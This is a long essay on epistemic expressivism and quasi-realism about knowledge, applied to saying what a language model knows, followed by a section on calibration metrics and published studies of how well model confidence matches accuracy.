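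Ridge's theory explicitly makes the cause of a judgment matter. The model in the earlier Burundi example was right only by accident, because it had learned from a mistaken table. A developer who discovered this would not endorse learning from that table, or any similar procedure, and so would stop saying that the model knows.

Kappel (2010), in *Expressivism about Knowledge and the Value of Knowledge*, objects that Field and Chrisman don't clearly separate knowledge from justification. Even if you know that Adrian is right about something, you can say that he is justified in believing it but ought to keep looking into it. If you say that he knows it, you can't add that he ought to keep looking. Kappel therefore proposes that to say Adrian knows something is to endorse a particular set of norms for his belief, which Kappel calls the k-norms. Roughly, they require Adrian to regard the belief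 as true, to stop doubting it and inquiring into it, and to act without allowing for the chance that it is false. He should not, for example, be willing to bet against it. To call his belief merely justified is to endorse weaker norms, which let him act on it but may also require him to allow for error and look for more evidence.

Kappel illustrates why such norms are useful with a traveller who vaguely remembers that a flight leaves at two. It makes sense for the traveller to check the booking. After that, the traveller could worry about a misprint, but at some point the chance of a mistake is too small to be worth more checking, and treating the departure time as known saves that effort.

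On Kappel's account, Ana and Bill accept the same k-norms, because anyone who rejected them would not be talking about knowledge. They agree about what follows from calling the answer knowledge, but disagree about whether a 96% record is good enough to call it that. On Chrisman's account, they disagree about which norms to accept. The two accounts may be closer than this suggests, since Chrisman has pointed out that being entitled to a belief could just mean being allowed to treat it as the k-norms say.

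Suppose the model can search the web before it answers. "It's justified in thinking that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but it should look it up" sounds fine. "It knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but it should look it up" sounds odd, and Kappel's account explains why. But knowing something doesn't always remove the need to check it. A pilot who knows that the fuel tanks are full still has to go through the checklist. Kappel might reply that airlines require the checklist because pilots sometimes wrongly think they know.

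In all these accounts, the attitude belongs to the speaker. Jonathan Kvanvig objected to expressivism that a highly intelligent being with no feelings, as he supposes Star Trek's Spock to be, could still know things. Carter and Chrisman answer that the view concerns the state of mind of the person who attributes the knowledge. So a developer can be an expressivist about what a model knows without supposing that the model has any attitudes. The developer doesn't have to be pleased about what the model knows, either. They may be dismayed that it knows somebody's home address and still think that anyone who wanted the address could rely on its answer.

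Some evaluations seem to involve no endorsement. In *Expressivism and Convention-Relativism about Epistemic Discourse*, Hazlett discusses Ernest Sosa's example of a gun expert who comes to abhor guns but remains an excellent judge of them. The expert can still call a gun excellent, meaning only that it does well by the standards of people who value guns. Hazlett thinks that much talk about good and bad belief works like this. He leaves attributions of knowledge aside, but the point seems to apply to a quizmaster who reports that a contestant knows the capital of Chad without intending to rely on the answer or close any inquiry. An expressivist could say that such uses depend on others in which people do vouch for answers, but would need to argue for this.

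### Where the facts stop

Kappel illustrates what an attribution adds to the facts with an example he admits is crude. S has a true belief that p. She formed it by a method M that is 85% reliable when she uses it in circumstances of a certain kind, and her actual circumstances are of that kind. She also has beliefs about whether it is proper to rely on M for her purposes. On this basis, a speaker A says that S knows that p.

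According to Kappel, when A says that S knows, A is evaluating S's belief, given how S came to hold it. A is not merely repeating the facts about that belief, or reporting a further fact, namely that S knows. Kappel calls the facts behind such an evaluation "epistemically relevant facts". They include whether a belief is true, how reliable a method is, what S would have believed in other circumstances, and how probable the evidence makes the belief. An expressivist can regard all of these as objective. Expressivists and realists disagree only about the step from facts like these to "S knows".

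The example illustrates the view but doesn't prove it. A process reliabilist could say that knowing is having a true belief from a reliable enough process, and that A has reported a further fact after all, which is that 85% is enough. The expressivist will ask what could make 85% enough. Part of the answer seems to be what people want to do with the belief. Suppose a check costs $2 and always catches a mistake. If acting on a wrong answer costs $10, relying on the method without checking costs an average of 0.15 × $10 = $1.50 per answer, so not checking is cheaper. If a wrong answer costs $100, the average cost is $15, so checking is cheaper. The method is 85% reliable in both cases, but ignoring the possibility of error makes sense only in the first.

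A realist can accept this and count the consequences of error among the facts that determine whether S knows. Some invariantists hold that a person needs more evidence to know something when more depends on it for them. This view is harder to apply to a language model, which loses nothing by giving a wrong answer. The realist would have to say whether the consequences for the developer or for the user count instead, and a model might then know something when one user asks but not when another does. An expressivist would expect that, since the two users have different reasons to rely on the answer.

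### The Frege-Geach problem

People also use "knows" in sentences that don't express approval of anyone's belief. Consider this argument:

1. If the model knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda, then it can answer without searching the web.
2. The model knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda.
3. Therefore it can answer without searching the web.

Someone who asserts the first premise is not vouching for the model and may even think it knows nothing. So if "the model knows" gets its meaning from the approval it expresses, it seems to mean something different in each premise. But the argument is obviously valid, and it would not be if the phrase changed meaning between premises. This is the Frege-Geach problem, which Peter Geach raised in 1965 using an idea of Gottlob Frege's. It affects expressivism about ethics as well as about knowledge.

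Mixed theories have the easiest reply. Chrisman explains it with an idea from A. J. Ayer, who thought that "Your stealing that money was wrong" states that you stole the money and adds a note of contempt, which a special exclamation mark could express equally well. Let N be the norms that a speaker accepts, and let "!!" express acceptance of N. The premises become:

1. If N entitles the model to its true belief about Burundi, then it can answer without searching the web!!
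2. N entitles the model to its true belief about Burundi!!

The same statement about N now appears in both premises, so the conclusion follows. A speaker who asserts only the first premise accepts N but doesn't say that the model's belief satisfies it, which is the result we wanted. Carr similarly observes in *Ecumenical Expressivism Ecumenicized* that the belief component lets these theories avoid the hardest versions of the problem.

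This reply works for one person's reasoning but is less convincing for a conversation. Suppose Bill asserts the first premise and Ana asserts the second. N then stands for Bill's 99% standard in one premise and Ana's 90% standard in the other, so the conclusion doesn't follow, although anyone listening would draw it. Contextualism has the same problem, and a mixed theory has it too, because it uses the contextualist's account of the factual part.

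A pure theory like Gibbard's has no belief component to carry the meaning from one premise to the other. Simon Blackburn suggests that asserting a conditional "ties one to a tree" of commitments, so that anyone who accepts the conditional premise must either accept the conclusion or reject the other premise. Chrisman finds this promising but thinks that it abandons a central idea of expressivism, because the sentence's meaning then comes from its role in inference instead of the state of mind it expresses. Mark Schroeder worked out in detail how an expressivist could keep that idea, but his account had to treat every statement, including "Grass is green", as expressing a desire-like attitude. Schroeder himself called this an "extremely unpromising" hypothesis about natural language.

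Chrisman came to think that even a technically adequate solution would miss something, because expressivists treat "knows" too much like a label for things the speaker approves of. To understand the word, he argues, people also need to grasp what follows from using it. If S knows that p, then p is true and S believes it. If I know that p, I can decide to stop inquiring and act as if p is true. Chrisman now favours inferentialism, on which these connections give the word its meaning. He thinks this view can still do without epistemic facts, because some of the connections lead to intentions and not just to further beliefs. A developer attracted to expressivism mainly because it avoids such facts could accept inferentialism instead.

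### What the attitude motivates

Desires and plans move people to do things. If attributing knowledge expresses such a state, we should be able to say what that state moves people to do. Duval and Côté-Bouchard argue that expressivists have no good account of this, and that their view is untenable without one.

Expressivists have difficulty explaining how judging that I ought to believe something could move me to believe it. Desires and plans lead to action through intentions, and most philosophers deny that anyone can believe something just by intending to. If someone offered you $100 to believe that Burundi is north of Rwanda, you couldn't simply do it. The judgment might produce the belief in some looser way, but Cameron Boult and Sebastian Köhler have pointed out that nobody has explained what this looser kind of motivation is. Duval and Côté-Bouchard add that the rival view, cognitivism,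 has a simple explanation. If the judgment that I ought to believe p is itself an ordinary belief, I can infer p from it, much as I can infer p from "p and q".

Kappel and Emil Moeller proposed in 2014 that judging that S knows that p motivates the speaker to stop inquiring into p. Duval and Côté-Bouchard think this motive is unnecessary. Since "know" is factive, anyone who judges that S knows that p already takes p to be true, so they have an answer to their question and no reason to keep inquiring.

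This seems right about the speaker's own inquiry. But Kappel's k-norms also apply to S's inquiry, where the explanation is incomplete. In the case of Adrian, you are sure that p is true and still think he should keep looking into it. So taking p to be true can't be what leads you to tell someone else to stop.

Duval and Côté-Bouchard also consider habits, such as trusting reliable sources. Forming a habit of belief just by intending to seems no easier than forming a belief that way. We have more control over habits of inquiry, such as checking a newspaper's reputation, but speakers often don't know which habits they would be endorsing. Many people would say that Anthony Fauci was justified in what he believed about COVID-19 and inflammation, with no idea how an immunologist evaluates a study.

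Gibbard has suggested that people who judge that they ought to believe something under certain conditions, and then notice that they have failed to, may have an "oops" feeling. Duval and Côté-Bouchard grant that this happens but ask how the feeling leads anyone to correct the mistake. If the feeling contains the information that the mistake was about, say, the safety of a particular vaccine, it works like a belief and brings back the problem about motivating beliefs. If it only signals that something went wrong, it doesn't explain how the person arrives at the right belief.

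They think the best response is that the attitude motivates speech. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard held that accepting a norm includes a tendency to avow it in discussion. Likewise, someone who endorses epistemic norms might be moved to state them when they are relevant, criticise arguments that violate them and praise arguments that conform to them. For example, they might object that a whole case rests on the testimony of a known liar. People in many cultures argue like this, so something must motivate them. The response would also let expressivists give the same account of moral and epistemic discussion.

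Duval and Côté-Bouchard then raise a problem for their own response. People may just have a general desire to speak up when they disagree with what others say. In their example, Julie might criticise Michael's argument because it conflicts with her belief that it rained this morning, and that belief is not an epistemic norm. A cognitivist can explain epistemic criticism by combining this general desire with ordinary beliefs about who knows what. Expressivists would have to show that a special state of endorsement explains something more. Duval and Côté-Bouchard suspect this would be difficult but can't show it is impossible, so they remain undecided whether the response succeeds. If it fails, they think we may have to reject epistemic expressivism altogether.

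An expressivist could look for the extra explanation in cases where we criticize people who are right. When a model correctly says that Burundi is south of Rwanda, a tester can agree and still mark the answer as a lucky guess, so a desire to speak up when others say something that clashes with our own views doesn't explain the criticism. The cognitivist would have to add a desire that answers come from good methods, which is very similar to the endorsement that expressivists describe. But the cognitivist can still say that this desire is separate from the judgment that the model doesn't know, since someone who didn't care about good methods could make the same judgment and keep quiet.

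## Whether quasi-realism can keep truth, fact and error

If saying that a model knows something partly expresses an attitude, it may be unclear how the statement could be true or mistaken. Simon Blackburn developed quasi-realism to answer this kind of question about ethics, and later extended it to knowledge. A quasi-realist starts with people who need to decide which answers to rely on and who discuss those decisions with each other. The quasi-realist then tries to explain why these people would come to talk about truth, facts and mistakes, without assuming at the outset that there are facts about who knows what. Gamester (2022) points out in *Fallibility without Facts* that such expressivists do not usually deny that there are normative facts, but claim to have earned the right to talk about them.

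### From "the model knows" to "it is a fact"

Consider a developer who says each of these in turn:

1. The model knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda.
2. It is true that the model knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda.
3. It is a fact that the model knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda.
4. There are facts about what the model knows.

On the deflationary account of truth, the second sentence commits the developer to nothing more than the first does. So an expressivist who has explained what the first expresses, such as a plan to rely on the model about Rwanda, has also explained the second. The third follows if "it is a fact that" works in the same way, and the fourth generalizes from the third. Gamester notes that expressivists can treat talk of properties similarly, so that "the model has the property of knowing where Burundi is" is a long-winded version of the first sentence.

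The usual explanation for why we have the word "true", if it adds so little, is that it lets people endorse statements without repeating them. A manager who says "everything in the test report is true" endorses every sentence in it, including those about what the model knows. Field, a deflationist, says this logical role is as important for normative claims as for any others.

These steps give nobody a reason to accept the first sentence. Someone who thinks the model only guessed will reject the first three. The steps also do not begin with "I approve of the model's answer". Saying that the model knows may express approval, but it does not mean the same as saying that one approves, so the developer can't establish that the model knows by pointing to their own attitude.

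### Objectivity within the practice

Realists also say that what a model knows does not depend on anyone's approval. They say, for example, that lucky guessing would not be knowledge even if everyone approved of it. Expressivists can accept this, because they deny that "the model knows" reports our attitudes. If it meant "we approve of the model's belief", universal approval would turn guesses into knowledge.

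When we imagine a world in which everyone approves of lucky guesses, we still judge the guesses by our current standards. We would not rely on them, and everyone's approval in that world gives us no reason to start. So a quasi-realist can sincerely assert the claim about lucky guessing. On their reading, it expresses a refusal to rely on guesses, whatever anyone thinks of them. Blackburn argued the same way about cruelty in *Spreading the Word* (1984). Kicking dogs would be wrong even if we felt differently about it, because it harms the dog.

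Suppose a company decides that every right answer counts as knowledge, and all its staff agree. A model that guesses at random on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, so the company reports that the model knows 25 things. If the model guessed again on those 25 questions, it would get only about six right. A quasi-realist can say that the company is wrong, and that it would still be wrong even if the quasi-realist agreed with it. The quasi-realist's reason would be the same as a realist's, that the guesses are poorly connected to the truth.

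A realist may object that this turns independence from our attitudes into one more thing we have an attitude about. The quasi-realist will ask what else there is to explain, once we have said why it is bad to rely on guesses. This seems a good answer about guessing, since almost everybody would maintain that a guess isn't knowledge, whatever anyone thought. Numerical thresholds are less clear. Few people would insist that knowledge requires 95% reliability and would have required it whatever anyone thought, so a quasi-realist might treat the threshold as less objective than the verdict on guessing.

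### Mistaken standards

Realists can also say "I might be wrong", and deflationary truth doesn't help quasi-realists make sense of this. If Ana thinks that the model knows, she can call it a fact that the model knows. But as Gamester observes, this gives her no way to understand how the facts could differ from what she thinks they are, because talk of facts only restates her judgments.

An expressivist can easily explain some of the mistakes Ana might have made. She may have miscounted the model's right answers, or the map may be out of date. It is harder to explain how her standard could be mistaken. She accepts 90% reliability as enough for knowledge, and the expressivist can't assume from the start that there is an independent fact about the right standard for her to have missed. Blackburn called expressions of one's own moral fallibility the hardest context for his view.

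His solution, in *Ruling Passions* (1998), begins with qualities he admires in people who make judgments, such as information, imagination, maturity and coherence. Other people form bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and it would be "unpardonably smug" to assume that he never does. So when Ana says her standard might be mistaken, she is allowing that she might give it up if she improved in these ways. She might learn, for example, that a model with a 90% record makes most of its mistakes about medicines. Blackburn compares this self-examination to inspecting a boat at sea, because we can check any part of our outlook, but only by relying on another part.

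Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), accepts that this explains many of our worries about being wrong, but argues that it fails for fundamental errors. Egan's paper is about morality. Applied to Ana and to Bill, who requires 99%, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. For Ana to think that her standard might be mistaken is for her to think that some improvement might lead her to abandon it.
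2. Suppose that no improvement would. Then Ana can make no sense of the idea that her standard is mistaken anyway.
3. Suppose that no improvement would lead Bill to abandon his standard either. Ana still disagrees with it, so she thinks that it is mistaken.
4. So Ana has to regard herself as immune to a kind of error that Bill can make.

Bill can say the same about Ana, but neither has any reason to think they are special. Egan therefore uses Blackburn's own word, "smug", to criticize him.

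In *Gibbardian Humility*, Lenman (2014) replies that smugness is a vice in how people conduct disagreements, and that quasi-realists can show as much humility as they expect from others. This seems right about how Ana should treat Bill. But she could be very humble in conversation and still be unable to make sense of one kind of error in her own case.

Gamester's more theoretical reply is that when two reasonable outlooks disagree at the most basic level, and improvement would not bring them together, it may be indeterminate which is correct. Ana should then stop saying that Bill is wrong, and the difference between them disappears. If this applies to the 90% and 99% standards, there is no determinate answer to whether a model with a 96% record knows where Burundi is. An absolutist like Boghossian would not accept this indeterminacy, but it would give the developer a reason to report the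 96% instead of insisting on the word "knows".

Even so, it seems coherent to say that a standard might survive every improvement and still be wrong. Gamester thinks expressivists have to make sense of this too. A realist can do so easily but would be no better at detecting the error, because by hypothesis no further information or reflection would reveal it.

### Whether expressivists can argue for their view

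Someone can argue for expressivism about ethics without making moral judgments, but arguing for expressivism about knowledge requires claiming that there are good reasons to believe it, which is an epistemic judgment. Jonathan Kvanvig, Terence Cuneo and Michael Lynch have each argued that this makes the view self-defeating, though they identify different problems.

Kvanvig's argument, from *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), targets Field:

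1. Anyone who defends a theory presupposes that some epistemic norms are true, for instance norms about what makes one explanation better than another.
2. According to expressivists, epistemic norms are neither true nor false.
3. So anyone who defends expressivism presupposes something that expressivists reject.

Carter and Chrisman reply that the second premise fits early expressivists like A. J. Ayer, who held that at least some normative claims cannot be true or false, but not recent expressivists. A deflationist like Field can call an epistemic norm true, and by doing so he commits himself only to the norm.

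Kvanvig could say that he meant the stronger claim that anyone who argues for a theory presupposes objective facts about justification. Carter and Chrisman doubt that arguing requires this. They compare the arguer to someone who proves a theorem by deriving a contradiction from its denial. Intuitionist logic, a rival system, does not allow all proofs of this kind. The person giving the proof need not think there is an objective fact about which logic is correct. They may simply have adopted a policy of using classical logic, and the proof should convince anyone with the same policy. It will not convince people with a different policy, but a realist's arguments have the same limitation, because nobody can persuade an audience that rejects every standard the argument relies on.

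Deflationary truth doesn't answer Cuneo's argument in *The Normative Web*, because he already grants that an expressivist can call epistemic claims true in a deflationary sense. But he takes the expressivist to hold that there are no epistemic facts, only "quasi-facts", and he asks from what perspective anyone could say so. In ordinary life people give reasons and weigh evidence, which Cuneo calls the internal perspective. To deny that there are epistemic facts, the expressivist supposedly has to step outside it and take the external perspective of a philosopher describing the natural world. But philosophers who describe the world also give reasons and weigh evidence. So someone taking the external perspective would think both that there are epistemic reasons and that there are none.

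Carter and Chrisman concede that some expressivists, including Blackburn, have written about ethics in terms of an external perspective, but they deny that expressivism about knowledge needs one. In their view, an expressivist only has to change the subject, from what epistemic facts are to what people do when they evaluate beliefs. One can investigate this while continuing to evaluate beliefs. Similarly, a philosopher can explain how the word "not" works, and conclude that it doesn't stand for an ingredient of the world called negativity, while using "not" throughout.

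Carter and Chrisman also consider a version of Cuneo's argument that does not rely on perspectives. It holds that some epistemic claims are true and that any true claim is a fact, so there are epistemic facts, but expressivists deny that there are any. Carter and Chrisman reject this last step, because expressivists can accept that there are epistemic facts if they understand "fact" in a deflationary way. This seems to remove the contradiction, but it also removes the plainest way for expressivists to say how they differ from realists.

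Lynch's argument, from *Truth, Value and Epistemic Expressivism* (2009), is about the value of truth. It has four steps:

1. It is correct to believe something if and only if it is true. Anyone who inquires is therefore committed to thinking it good to believe all and only the truths among the propositions they might consider.
2. For an expressivist account of this commitment to make sense, we must be able to take up a standpoint that is disengaged from it.
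3. But working out an account is a form of inquiry, so nobody can do it from such a standpoint.
4. So an expressivist account of the value of truth does not make sense.

Sinclair (2011), in *Expressivism and the Value of Truth*, distinguishes two meanings of "disengaged standpoint". The first is explaining why people value truth without valuing it oneself, and Lynch may be right that no inquirer can do this. The second is explaining why people value truth without using the claim that truth is good in the explanation. Expressivists only need to do the second, and Lynch has not shown that they can't. A chemist who studies combustion presumably wants a true theory, but the theory doesn't include the claim that truth is good. Sinclair adds that realists and error theorists also try to explain what it is to value truth, so Lynch's argument would count against them too.

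Carter and Chrisman reply to Lynch that people can be committed to valuing something without being committed to the existence of a special property of value. People who campaign for a candidate commit themselves to valuing the candidate's success, but they need not think that their candidate has more of a property called political value. Likewise, inquirers can be committed to valuing truth without being committed to the existence of such a property. Carter and Chrisman also question Lynch's first step. Perhaps belief aims at knowledge, and at truth only because knowledge requires it. A lucky guess that someone believed would then be true but still fall short of what a belief should be.

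Lynch may still be right that anyone who inquires has to value truth. But that wouldn't explain what valuing truth consists in, and expressivism is a view about that.

Kappel (2011), in *Is Epistemic Expressivism Dialectically Incoherent?*, treats the three arguments as versions of one objection, that no coherent perspective exists from which to assert or defend expressivism. He concludes that the objection fails and that any real difficulties for the view lie elsewhere. His idea of epistemically relevant facts, from his earlier paper, suggests one way for expressivists to defend their view. They can argue that certain considerations make expressivism more probable than its rivals, and they regard this as an ordinary factual claim. When they add that they are justified in believing expressivism, they endorse relying on those considerations. A critic who asked them to show that this endorsement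 is objectively correct would be assuming the realism in dispute.

An expressivist could also apply the view only to claims about what is valuable for its own sake in inquiry, as Ahlstrom-Vij (2011) does in *Moderate epistemic expressivism*. He holds that these claims express commitments to particular goals, and that there are at least two defensible views of what the goals are. He argues that this position survives the objections to more radical versions.

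The charge of self-defeat looks more serious for error theorists, who do not accept epistemic facts even in a deflationary sense. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Cuneo argues that if the error theory is true, there can be no reason to believe anything, including the error theory. The theory could still be true, since a claim can be true when nobody has a reason to believe it. Philosophers also disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about whether the lack of a reason counts against the theory and whether anyone could really believe it. Olson can make this result less damaging, since his version of the theory still lets him recommend his arguments to anyone who wants true beliefs.

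### What is left to dispute

Quasi-realism becomes harder to distinguish from realism each time quasi-realists give a deflationary account of another word. They began with "true" and went on to "fact" and "property". They can do the same with "belief" and "represents", and say that Ana believes that the model knows and that her belief represents the model as knowing. They also agree that what the model knows does not depend on anyone's approval. They then accept every sentence of minimal realism, so it is unclear what they and realists still disagree about. James Dreier named this the problem of creeping minimalism in 2004, "minimalism" being another word for the deflationary approach.

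Dreier himself proposes that realists and quasi-realists disagree about how to explain what it is to make a normative judgment. Golub's *Metasemantic expressivism and the question of realism part 2* summarizes him as saying that realists appeal to normative facts and properties, while expressivists appeal to desire-like attitudes. For example, Ana judges that the model knows where Burundi is. The realist and the quasi-realist can both cite the model's 96% record to explain why she thinks so, but they disagree about what it is for her to think so. A realist will say that she represents the model as having the property of knowing. A quasi-realist will say that she plans to rely on the model, or accepts norms that its answer meets. The quasi-realist agrees that her judgment is about whether the model knows, but explains this by her plans or the norms she accepts, without appealing to knowing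 itself.

Simpson (2020), in *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism*, considers Dreier's proposal almost correct. The proposal needs care with false judgments. If the model doesn't know where Burundi is, there is no fact of its knowing, so no such fact can explain what Ana thinks. The realist should instead appeal to the property of knowing, which she wrongly attributes to the model. Error theorists are also hard to classify, since they don't believe in epistemic facts but agree with realists that Ana's judgment is an attempt to describe one. That suggests drawing the line between realism and quasi-realism at whether the judgment's job is to describe, in some sense of "describe" that deflation has not already made available to everyone. Dreier (2018), in *The real and the quasi-real*, a survey written after his proposal, gives up looking for a single true distinction and allows that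 different ways of drawing the line suit different purposes.

Dreier's explanatory proposal would make little difference to which tests a developer runs. The realist and the quasi-realist would both want to know whether the answer is true, whether the model holds it, and how reliable the process behind it is. They would differ over how reliable the process must be. Suppose, as a realist might, that knowing just is holding a true belief from a process that is at least 95% reliable. Then a tester who uses a 90% threshold has misdescribed the model. For a quasi-realist, the tester has adopted a policy. The quasi-realist can call that policy mistaken, but would argue against it by showing what happens to people who rely on answers that pass at 90%. More test questions would make the estimate of the model's reliability more precise, but they would not settle whether 90% is enough.

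Some realists, such as Kornblith and Williamson, think that knowledge helps to explain behaviour, like that of Williamson's burglar, and tests could bear more directly on this claim. A quasi-realist would expect a list of a model's beliefs, their truth and the reliability of the mechanism behind them to predict what the model does just as well as crediting it with knowledge. If crediting it with knowledge predicted better, the quasi-realist would have trouble treating "knows" as a word we add after explaining the behaviour.

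## Calibration tests and the confidence they attribute to models

To test whether a model gives any warning when it is likely to be wrong, a developer can ask for a probability with each answer and compare the probabilities with the results. A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and the same holds for every other level of confidence. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that gets only 30% of a set of questions right is perfectly calibrated on them if it gives each answer a 30% probability.

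### How to score confidence

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives a confidence of 90% for 100 of its answers, and 80 of those are right. It gives a confidence of 30% for the other 100, and 30 of those are right.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, groups the answers into bins by stated confidence. It then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

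ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, conf_b is the average confidence in the bin, and acc_b is the share of the bin's answers that are right. The model's ECE is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 0.5 × |0.3 − 0.3| = 0.05.

The Brier score uses the individual answers. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

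Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

At 90% confidence, each right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 30%, each right answer adds 0.49 and each wrong one 0.09. The sum is 80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81 + 30 × 0.49 + 70 × 0.09 = 38, so the Brier score is 38/200 = 0.19. Lower is better for both scores.

Suppose another model gives the same 200 answers but says 55% every time. It gets 110 right, which is 55%, so its ECE is 0. Yet its confidence doesn't help tell the right answers from the wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that any model can get a perfect ECE if its constant confidence equals its overall accuracy. A third measure, AUROC, reveals this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

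| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 90% or 30% | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Always says 55% | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.50 |

A developer should prefer the model with the worse ECE. Once they know that the model is right 80% of the time when it says "90%", they can correct for this, bringing its ECE to 0 and its Brier score to 0.185. No correction can make the other model's constant 55% informative. However, the correction assumes that future questions will be like the test questions.

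The ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped into bins. If 40 of the answers given at 30% confidence had been right, the ECE would be 0.10 with one bin for each confidence level but 0 with a single bin, because the overconfidence and underconfidence would cancel out.

### The 2022 study

The best-known study of this kind is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. These were mostly plain text predictors without further training as chatbots.

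The researchers began with multiple-choice questions and measured the probability the model assigned to each option's letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, but both accuracy and calibration got worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above".

They then introduced two measures. For the first, P(True), the model answers a question. The researchers then show it the question and its answer in a new prompt, and ask whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True". They tested this on trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems, programming and Lambada, a task that involves completing a passage. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and the largest model's answers with a P(True)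 above 50% were right much more often than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own attempts at a question before asking about one of them also helped, especially when the answers were short.

The second measure, P(IK), is the probability that the model knows the answer ("IK" stands for "I know"), and it doesn't depend on any particular answer. The researchers added an extra output to the network and trained it to predict this probability from the model's own results. They had the model answer each question 30 times at a temperature of 1. If 20 of the answers were right, the training data contained 20 examples labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the ideal prediction was two thirds. "Knowing" the answer therefore meant that an answer sampled at random would be right.

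On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. It was less successful on unfamiliar tasks. When trained on trivia alone, it had an AUROC of only 0.61 on Lambada and a Brier score of 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50%. Training on four kinds of task, including Lambada, improved these figures to 0.85 and 0.11.

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, it rose to 78%, although they had trained it only on questions without articles.

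Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measures only how hard a question is for models in general. They compared two models of the same size, trained on different text, on the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions that only A got right and 41% on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 48% on the questions that only B got right and 41% on those that only A got right. So P(IK) carried some information about the particular model, but not much.

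### How well current models are calibrated

Developers now publish little about calibration. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the reports that accompanied major models after GPT-4, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no calibration results in any of them. The GPT-4 report was the last to include them, so the recent evidence comes mostly from outside researchers.

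Some calibration tests make models look extremely overconfident. When Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, first appeared, models got fewer than 10% right and had calibration errors above 80%. (These errors use a variant of the ECE that squares the gaps before averaging.) By August 2025, the most accurate model on the leaderboard got 25% right, with a calibration error of 50%. But *Humanity's Last Exam* accepted only questions that several leading models had failed. Choosing questions that models get wrong lowers accuracy without necessarily lowering confidence, so it tends to make models look overconfident.

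*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, with a plan published in advance. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were too confident on hard tests, such as logic puzzles from the law school admission test, but not confident enough on easy ones, such as science trivia. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people. It arises whenever confidence responds to difficulty, but less than accuracy does. For example, when a model had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, its confidence fell to 34% on average, but the true chance of success was about 10%.

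Newer models can do quite well on questions of mixed difficulty. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without special access, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

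Four studies from the second half of 2026 suggest that the task matters at least as much as the model:

- *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models available in June were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points, but that the leading models of July were nearly calibrated.
- *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested how well models answer questions from documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the documents were clean, and mildly overconfident when irrelevant material buried the evidence.
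- *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) asked models to judge whether text contained made-up claims. GPT-6 Sol had an ECE of 0.157. Among the study's main group of models, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and the choice of model for only 15%.
- *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict whether they would complete a task in a computer terminal before they tried it, which is a present-day counterpart of P(IK). All of them were overconfident. On a harder set of tasks they lowered their predictions, but by less than their success rate fell.

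In a fifth study, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. They then removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's forecasts implied that it would resolve about 54 of these, but it resolved nine.

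| Task | Model | Average confidence minus accuracy (points) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting AI-generated portraits | Claude Fable 5 | −5.7 | *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* |
| Spotting AI-generated portraits | GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.1 | *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* |
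| Terminal tasks (easier set) | GLM-5.2 | +13 | *Blind Spots* |
| Answering from documents | GPT-5.6 Sol | about +16 | *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* |
| Detecting made-up claims | GPT-6 Sol | +16 | *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* |
| Terminal tasks (easier set) | Qwen3.5-9B | +38 | *Blind Spots* |
| Resolving open conjectures | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | +51 | Khaitan and colleagues |

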